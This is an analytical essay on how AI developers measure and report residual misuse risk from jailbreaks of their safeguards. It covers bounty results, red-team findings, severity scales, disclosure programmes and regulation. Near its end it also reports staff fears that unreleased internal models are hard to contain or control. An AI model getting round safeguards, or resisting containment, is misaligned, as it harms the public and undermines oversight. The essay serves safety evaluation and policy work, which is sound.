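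Anthropic used a numerical threshold to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. In the trial behind its decision on Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53, which is below the threshold of 2.8. But Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points around the 63%, which would put the ratio anywhere between 2.0 and 3.0, even ignoring the uncertainty about the other group. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which was the right response. However, the threshold doesn't help in deciding whether those safeguards are good enough.

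Anthropic came closer to a target for the safeguards themselves with a forecast, which it quoted in its February report. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. The share of days depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long they last:

share of days = jailbreaks per year × days to fix each / 365

If four such jailbreaks appeared each year, Anthropic would have to fix each within about nine days to keep the days with an unfixed jailbreak to one in ten, or within 18 days to keep them to one in five.

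Anthropic did report against this forecast. It had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it introduced its upgraded classifiers. However, the jailbreaks that its bounty and outside red teams found privately had taken longer to fix than it hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. The public version of the report omits the fix times, so readers can't calculate how Anthropic would have done if those jailbreaks had leaked.

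The share of days is also a poor measure of protection against the attacker Anthropic worries about most, who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for 36 consecutive days and never again meets the one-in-ten target, but it may give this attacker enough time. The longest uninterrupted period during which a jailbreak works would be more informative.

Part of the evidence that no such jailbreak was public comes from companies that Anthropic pays to search the deep and dark web, which ordinary search engines don't cover. Anthropic acknowledges that a search of private spaces may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because the searchers couldn't get in. It had planned to analyse past traffic to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, but it lowered the priority of this work because the results had not been useful enough.

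### "No universal jailbreak"

Anthropic has reported for several systems that testers found no universal jailbreak. In January 2026, it reported none in 198,000 attempts on its production classifiers. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, called the result impressive but noted that testers had still found narrower jailbreaks, and that UK AISI developed a more powerful automated attack the following month. A public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts, according to SC Media. None produced a universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing.

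For Fable 5.1, the security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this result doesn't rule out similar testers finding one every 25 hours on average. UK AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. If Trajectory Labs could break Fable 5.1 that easily, 74 hours without success would be very unlikely, so the result is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is harder to break than that. It is weak evidence about whether an attacker with several hundred hours would succeed.

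Bounties can miss weaknesses in safeguards. In October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties on its biological classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

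The 24 results are not independent, because the same questions recur and a technique that works on one classifier may work on the next. Even so, the bounty hunters evidently missed many of these classifiers' weaknesses. Anthropic did not state how complete the best answers were, so we can't tell whether its system found a universal jailbreak. The company had aimed to outperform its bounty hunters by January 2027 and did so early. This should help find weaknesses before attackers do, but a bounty that finds no weaknesses should now reassure us less than before.

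Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the August report, in which UK AISI appears to be much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. There is no reason to think UK AISI finds all of them either.

### "No critical severity jailbreak"

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. To qualify for that rating on the draft scale Anthropic developed with other companies, a jailbreak must be easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak known to only a few experts might not qualify, even if it gave them access to all of the model's capabilities. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

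The rating also depends on what other tools can do. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic rates a jailbreak as severe only if it gives attackers something they could not readily get elsewhere, or saves them a lot of skill, time or money on a harmful task. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But as open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak will be rated lower, even though the safeguards are no stronger and attackers are no worse off.

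A jailbreak also has to break a rule, and Anthropic changed the rules between versions. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which Fable 5 blocked. Most of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore no longer count as a jailbreak. The change is reasonable because defenders need this help and weaker models also provide it. However, the new rules alone could reduce the number of jailbreaks counted from one version to the next.

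Trajectory Labs' tests show how much the number of breaks depends on who interprets the results. The company reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work and that in the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that its policy also allows. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model.

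Fable 5.1's behavior in those four sessions complied with Anthropic's rules. An estimate of residual risk, however, depends on whether the testers could have built the same exploits without it. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided. It could test this by giving one of those models the same tasks alone. If that model succeeds, Fable 5.1 added little. If it fails, the four sessions are evidence of uplift that the safeguards did not prevent.

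### "Sufficiently minimize" and "significantly more robust"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The evidence supports the weaker claim that OpenAI built several layers of protection, had outsiders attack them, and worked to block the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. To show that the remaining risk is small enough, OpenAI would also need an estimate of that risk and a limit to compare it with.

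The results of independent tests of the biology safeguards seem to conflict. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%, and that it responded correctly to 99% of safe prompts. Without using a jailbreak, FAR.AI got a harmful answer from GPT-5.6 Sol on only one of its 360 goals. The two organisations may define dangerous requests differently, and SecureBio tested the model before release, so OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards afterwards. If the 66% also applied to the released version, about a third of the requests that SecureBio considers high-risk would need no jailbreak. Whether the safeguards are "sufficient" depends on how much those answers would help an attacker.

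OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attacks. This claim has better support because it only compares two models. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests and Astra failed to refuse 8.5%. If OpenAI trained Astra on attacks similar to those in the tests, the improvement against new attacks will be smaller. The comparison also does not establish that 8.5% is low enough.

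A claim about a safeguard is easier to prove when it is narrow. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports one such claim, that a new classifier blocks the technique behind the June suspension in "over 99% of cases". If the classifier blocked all of about 300 independent attempts, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the block rate is above 99%.

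### "Low, but still not negligible"

Anthropic has rated the catastrophic risk from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the category of known chemical and biological weapons. In February, it rated the corresponding risk from its earlier models "very low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since changed that rating to "low", because it had not considered the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models.

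The biological classifiers did not run on these platforms for almost a year. About 50,000 people had access, and according to Anthropic, many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. The February report had described regular tests to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on three platforms, but those tests could not detect a failure on a route they did not cover.

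Anthropic later had a model search all the human messages from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but only to the extent that the model would have recognised misuse. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help show how much it missed. Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

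Readers cannot easily tell how large a risk can be and still be called "low". The August report includes some numbers for novel weapons, which Mowshowitz discusses. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the resulting weapon is used or escapes. Multiplying the three gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the totals Mowshowitz quotes.

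The upper end is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that Covid-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. A 0.2% annual chance of an equally costly disaster is an expected loss of about $28 billion a year, and Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. The 0.2% figure appears to cover the whole threat, not only what AI adds to it. Still, readers who see only the word "low" would probably not guess that it is compatible with expected losses this large.

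Mowshowitz thinks several of the probabilities are too low, especially the chance that someone releases a finished weapon by accident. Mowshowitz also distrusts any argument that a disaster is unlikely because it requires several unlikely steps, but still considers "low, but not negligible" a reasonable rating for now.

### What reviewers object to

Critics have long complained that developers report results only with safeguards or only without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which examined models from 2024 and early 2025, found that only OpenAI had published both kinds of result, and only for its o1 model. The paper lists results without safeguards for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and results with safeguards for Google's Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had not detected "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 but gave few details, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model.

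The newer documents are much better, but part of the gap remains. The cyber benchmark scores in the Fable 5.1 card are for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. Anthropic gives none for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers triggered consistently on all of these tests and passed the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. That follows for someone whose requests are undisguised, like those in the benchmarks, but an attacker would disguise them. The red-team results are better evidence about attackers, but they come from far fewer tasks.

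Reviewers also object to vague terms and to the choice of threats. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks because an attacker who is stuck on one or two steps may need only one or two answers. If that is right, many narrower jailbreaks matter more than Anthropic assumes. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the August report leaves cyber attacks out of its main threats, even though the system cards devote so much space to them.

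Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders attack their models, but the companies usually decide what the testers can see and how to present the results. Outsiders can also review a developer's argument about risk, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did for the section of Anthropic's February report on AI systems that automate research. METR saw some unpublished material, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. The finding does not concern misuse, but it shows that a knowledgeable reader can reject a developer's argument without having a better estimate.

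The August report has not had a comparable review at the request of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can request one. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both think it should have one.

### How developers reply

Developers say that publishing too much detail would help attackers. Anthropic removes some information from its public documents for this reason, and some to protect trade secrets. In February, it removed the entire description of one of seven alternative routes to misuse, along with a section on its safeguards, so readers can't judge whether it has dealt with that threat.

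The argument for secrecy is convincing for descriptions of attacks and weak points, but much less so for numbers such as hours of testing or average repair times, which would be of little use to an attacker. Secrecy also doesn't rule out independent review, as METR's access to unpublished material shows. Anthropic gives its full roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it evidently considers the risk of leaks manageable even when many people have access.

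Anthropic has published one criticism of its own secrecy. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the part of the August report about the behaviour of Anthropic's models. The review criticised Anthropic for completely removing a highly informative incident when it could have published a general description. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

Another common reply is that safeguards and attacks keep changing, so developers test continuously and any fixed number would soon be out of date. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". OpenAI has turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Continuous testing is clearly better than a single round before launch. It also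 gives developers a steady supply of new results, so they can publish the failure rate for the last quarter even though they may be unable to promise a future rate.

The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. A company that looks for such failures and reports them will appear less safe than one that does neither. The number of problems in a risk report is therefore a poor basis for comparing developers, and readers who compare them this way give other developers a reason not to report their own failures.

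### Doubts among the staff

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back.

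The article is weak evidence about the misuse risk from current public models because it concerns unreleased models and seems to be mainly about what those models do on their own. "Many" could also mean a small share of the staff, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But employees can see test results and incidents that the public can't, so their doubts deserve more weight than those of most outsiders.

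Signs of the same problem had appeared earlier. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The article also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections.

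When a developer's tests no longer distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one, its verdict depends mostly on its staff's judgement. In that case, how many of the people who worked on the assessment disagreed with the company's conclusion, and why, is important evidence that a system card leaves out if it gives only the conclusion.

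## How to state a residual risk so that others can check it

Outsiders can check a claim about safeguards if they can repeat the test behind it or if some future event could prove it wrong. "Low, but still not negligible" meets neither condition. The usual summary of the pre-release tests on Claude Fable 5 is "No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours". This is better because it gives a count and an amount of effort, but readers have to guess what it implies about the next 1,000 hours.

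A developer can't honestly promise that nobody will ever get past its safeguards, so it has to state the rate at which attempts succeed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible prompt.

### One claim, rewritten

By the rule of three, if testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. The claim is then that, at 95% confidence, testers of this kind find universal jailbreaks at a rate below one per roughly 330 hours.

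This version sounds worse than the original, although the evidence is the same. It also makes a single universal jailbreak less embarrassing, because finding one in those 1,000 hours would have changed the bound from one per 330 hours to one per 210. "No universal jailbreak" makes the difference between zero and one look enormous, which gives a developer a strong reason to argue that a borderline case doesn't count.

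The most important words are "for testers of this kind". CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites Anthropic's Fable 5 model card as reporting that UK AISI took hours to jailbreak the model in a single exchange and days to make the jailbreak work in longer agentic tasks. If "hours" means ten hours, testers who find one jailbreak every 330 hours would have had a 3% chance of succeeding that quickly. The institute's jailbreak may not have met the bounty's definition of "universal". If it did, its testers were probably much better than the average bounty hunter or knew more about the system. Either way, someone who saw only the bounty result could badly underestimate what a skilled team can do.

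The full claim therefore needs conditions. In the table, an asterisk marks details invented to show how specific a developer should be.

| What to state | For the Fable 5 test |
|---|---|
| System and safeguards | Claude Fable 5 as launched on June 9, 2026, with all classifiers running* |
| Attacker assumed | A skilled outsider who works alone and has no inside information* |
| Requests | 40 private requests about cyber attacks. A jailbreak is universal if it works on at least 30* |
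| Testers | Over 1,000 hours in total, from 50 bounty hunters who spent about 20 hours each* |
| Stopping rule | Testing ended on a date fixed in advance* |
| Result | No universal jailbreak, so fewer than one per 330 hours at 95% confidence |
| Judge error | The judge recognised 90% of planted jailbreaks*, which loosens the bound to one per 300 hours |
| Known weaknesses | Two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks, and the one from UK AISI |
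| Baseline for uplift | An answer counts only if the best open-weight model of May 2026 can't give it* |
| Expiry date | December 9, 2026* |
| What forces a revision | Any change to the model or classifiers, or a universal jailbreak from any source* |

The stopping rule matters because a developer could keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose that testers find a jailbreak every 330 hours on average. They would have about a 5% chance of finding none in a 1,000-hour campaign, but about a 23% chance of finding none in at least one of five such campaigns. Developers should therefore report every campaign, including those in which testers found jailbreaks.

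The expiry date and the revision rule prevent developers from relying on outdated results. The version of Fable 5 in the table was on sale for only three days. Anthropic's later changes to the classifiers made some attacks harder and may have made others easier, so each change would have required a new test. Attacks also improve when the model stays the same. The six-month limit is arbitrary, but any limit requires the developer to reassess the risk.

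Even the full version describes only the safeguard. To state the residual risk, a developer has to add estimates of uplift and damage. In the earlier illustrative example, the safeguarded model added 25 expected deaths a year across five serious attempts, or five per attempt. If the developer knows each of the three inputs (the attackers' success rate against the safeguards, the uplift and the damage) only to within a factor of ten, an honest statement would be "about 5 deaths per serious attempt, with a range from 0.1 to 250". The developer should also say which inputs come from tests and which from expert judgement. The range is very wide, but critics can dispute a particular input, which they can't do when the developer only calls the risk "low".

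### Standards for reporting tests

Several organisations have published standards that cover parts of this list. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is sufficient. Following this order makes it harder to choose a goal after seeing the results. But the developer still chooses the goal, so it could follow every step and set a goal that is easy to meet.

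STREAM is a more detailed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each report contained some useful details that the others left out, so the developers could have improved their reports by copying one another.

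STREAM covers tests of a model's knowledge but not of its safeguards, so a developer could comply with it fully without publishing anything about jailbreaks. A well-reported test can also still be uninformative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach the top scores on the publicly described biology benchmarks, and that it is hard to be certain what those scores imply about real weapons.

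*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk, and include the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. That last figure matters because a model that refuses every request can get an excellent safety score.

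GovAI's report also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to assess the contractor platforms where its biological classifiers were not running, if it counted them as a major deployment. The report then sketches overall "safeguard levels" that combine all the layers. These would be easy to compare, but a single level could hide a weak layer behind a strong one, so developers should publish the separate results too.

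FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, by contrast, is a pass-or-fail test that requires models to resist a defined set of widely accessible attacks. FAR.AI also reports the model version, the week of testing, the reasoning setting and the judge's error rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore matches the table above more closely than most developers' documents do.

FAR.AI deliberately set a low bar, basing it on defences that several developers already use rather than on an estimate of how much risk society should accept. If the whole industry had weak defences, the standard would be weak too. Failing is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are poor, but passing, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, only rules out the most obvious weaknesses.

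### Scoring a single jailbreak

A claim also has to describe how serious the known weaknesses are, because a count alone does not distinguish a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose after Fable 5 returned. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes (capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability) and add up the scores. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

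Reviewers may raise the level set by the total, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. This is a good rule for a company that scores its own failures, although it can still be lenient when it scores the axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

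A jailbreak's severity score needs a date and a list of the tools that the reviewers compared the model with, because the score depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

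Adding the scores makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, as the formula for risk does. But the result is still a severity score, and such scores can mislead badly. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that companies that used severity scores alone to choose which software flaws to fix did no better than if they had chosen at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on these scores.

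Resilient Cyber's other main objection is that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS proposes a scale that partly addresses this. One of its four axes is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long agentic tasks. That axis would have distinguished the first version of UK AISI's Fable 5 jailbreak from the second.

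Scales can also rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a published formula with a maximum score of 10. The share of developers affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, and flexibility across subjects and danger of the answers for 30% each. Suppose there are five developers with one model each. A jailbreak that gets full marks for flexibility and danger but works on only one model scores 6.8. One that gets half marks for both but works on all five scores 7.0. If the first jailbreak works on the most capable model in the world, Anthropic's scale could easily reverse that order, because its ratings depend on what the attacker gains over existing tools.

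Anthropic drafted the scale with other technology companies, and Resilient Cyber doubts that outsiders will trust a scale maintained by the companies it rates. It would prefer that an independent security body such as OWASP maintain the scale, though its author is a founding member of a competing project there. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system. A shared scale is better than one for each company, but the Forum's members are also AI developers.

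### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. METR (2025) turned the code's safety chapter into an example framework for an imaginary developer. The framework includes assessment by independent outsiders, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a review at least once a year or after a material change.

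The code comes closer than any other rule in force to requiring a statement of residual risk. A developer has to define in advance how much risk it will accept and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is within that limit. But the developer sets the limit, the public sees at most a summary, and the code allows exceptions to outside testing, for example if the developer can't find a qualified tester.

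California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure to the public. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outsiders were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a developer can comply by reporting that there was none.

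SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage exaggeration, but it may also discourage precision, because a published rate is easier to prove wrong than a description such as "low". Lawmakers could remove this incentive to be vague by requiring numbers and protecting developers whose honest estimates prove mistaken.

These rules have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

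The United States has no comparable federal law. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance, which developers are free to ignore. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that Congress was considering three major proposals and had passed none. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

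*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, also calls for examiners inside companies, and would have government agencies define hazard levels with required safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. A claim like "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" lacks a limit that the developer did not choose, and these levels would supply one. The proposal allows six months to write them. That seems optimistic for biology, where researchers who tried to set a numerical limit found the evidence insufficient.

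### Openness without helping attackers

Developers' usual objection, that disclosure helps attackers, is weak for most items in the list of conditions. Failure rates could tell an attacker which model to try first, but anyone can find that out cheaply by trying a few known jailbreaks on each. Epoch AI also thinks that fear of helping attackers is unlikely to be the whole reason why developers reveal so little about their biological tests. The objection is much stronger for working jailbreaks and for some test requests. A sensible division might look like this:

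| Information | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Failure rates, hours of testing, judge errors, repair times | Everyone, immediately |
| General description of a jailbreak | Everyone, after a fix or a fixed delay |
| Test requests and full transcripts | Auditors and vetted researchers |
| Working jailbreaks | Auditors and every affected developer |

Some testers already publish their findings while withholding some of the details. FAR.AI published a redacted report after giving the companies the full version so that they could correct errors. It offers the full version on request to governments, other developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

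Redaction works only if someone trustworthy sees what was removed. SB 53 lets developers remove material to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An auditor with full access could also check that the redacted parts support the published conclusion. Auditors could leak the material, but a few with security clearances would probably add little to the risk of a leak.

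People outside the companies also find jailbreaks, and often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete reporting route. For chemical and biological jailbreaks, both require finders to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

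Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because they take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even if fixes are slow, that is hardly a reason not to want the report. Developers may also have a legal reason to stay silent, since a record of known dangers could later help someone sue them.

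Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 shows that a more open channel is possible. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays no reward, and Anthropic set it up only after the government forced the model offline.

Outside evaluators can set their own disclosure terms as well. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of the most serious flaws, including universal jailbreaks, but leaves the evaluator free to publish. This is a reasonable compromise because a developer that gets advance notice but no veto has a reason to fix the flaws quickly.

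Governments also need a formal way to receive and check reports of jailbreaks. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, concerns about Fable 5's safeguards reached officials informally, and the officials improvised their response. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process in which experts reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models and rate its severity before the government responds. In June, such a process could have established early on whether weaker models gave the same answers.

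Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports about all developers' models, grade the reports by one standard, notify every affected company, and allow publication after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI to the center. Neither Barton-Cooper nor Gleave is neutral, since Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored. But readers can check much of what they say against the programmes' published terms.

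A clearinghouse would face two dangers that its software counterpart largely avoids. Spies and criminals would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks for many companies' models. Delaying publication until a flaw is fixed also protects AI models less than software, because a variation on the published technique may still work. The clearinghouse could reduce both dangers by deleting working prompts once developers have reproduced them and by publishing only general descriptions. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. If it also recorded duplicate reports, outsiders could estimate how many flaws a developer's own testing had missed.
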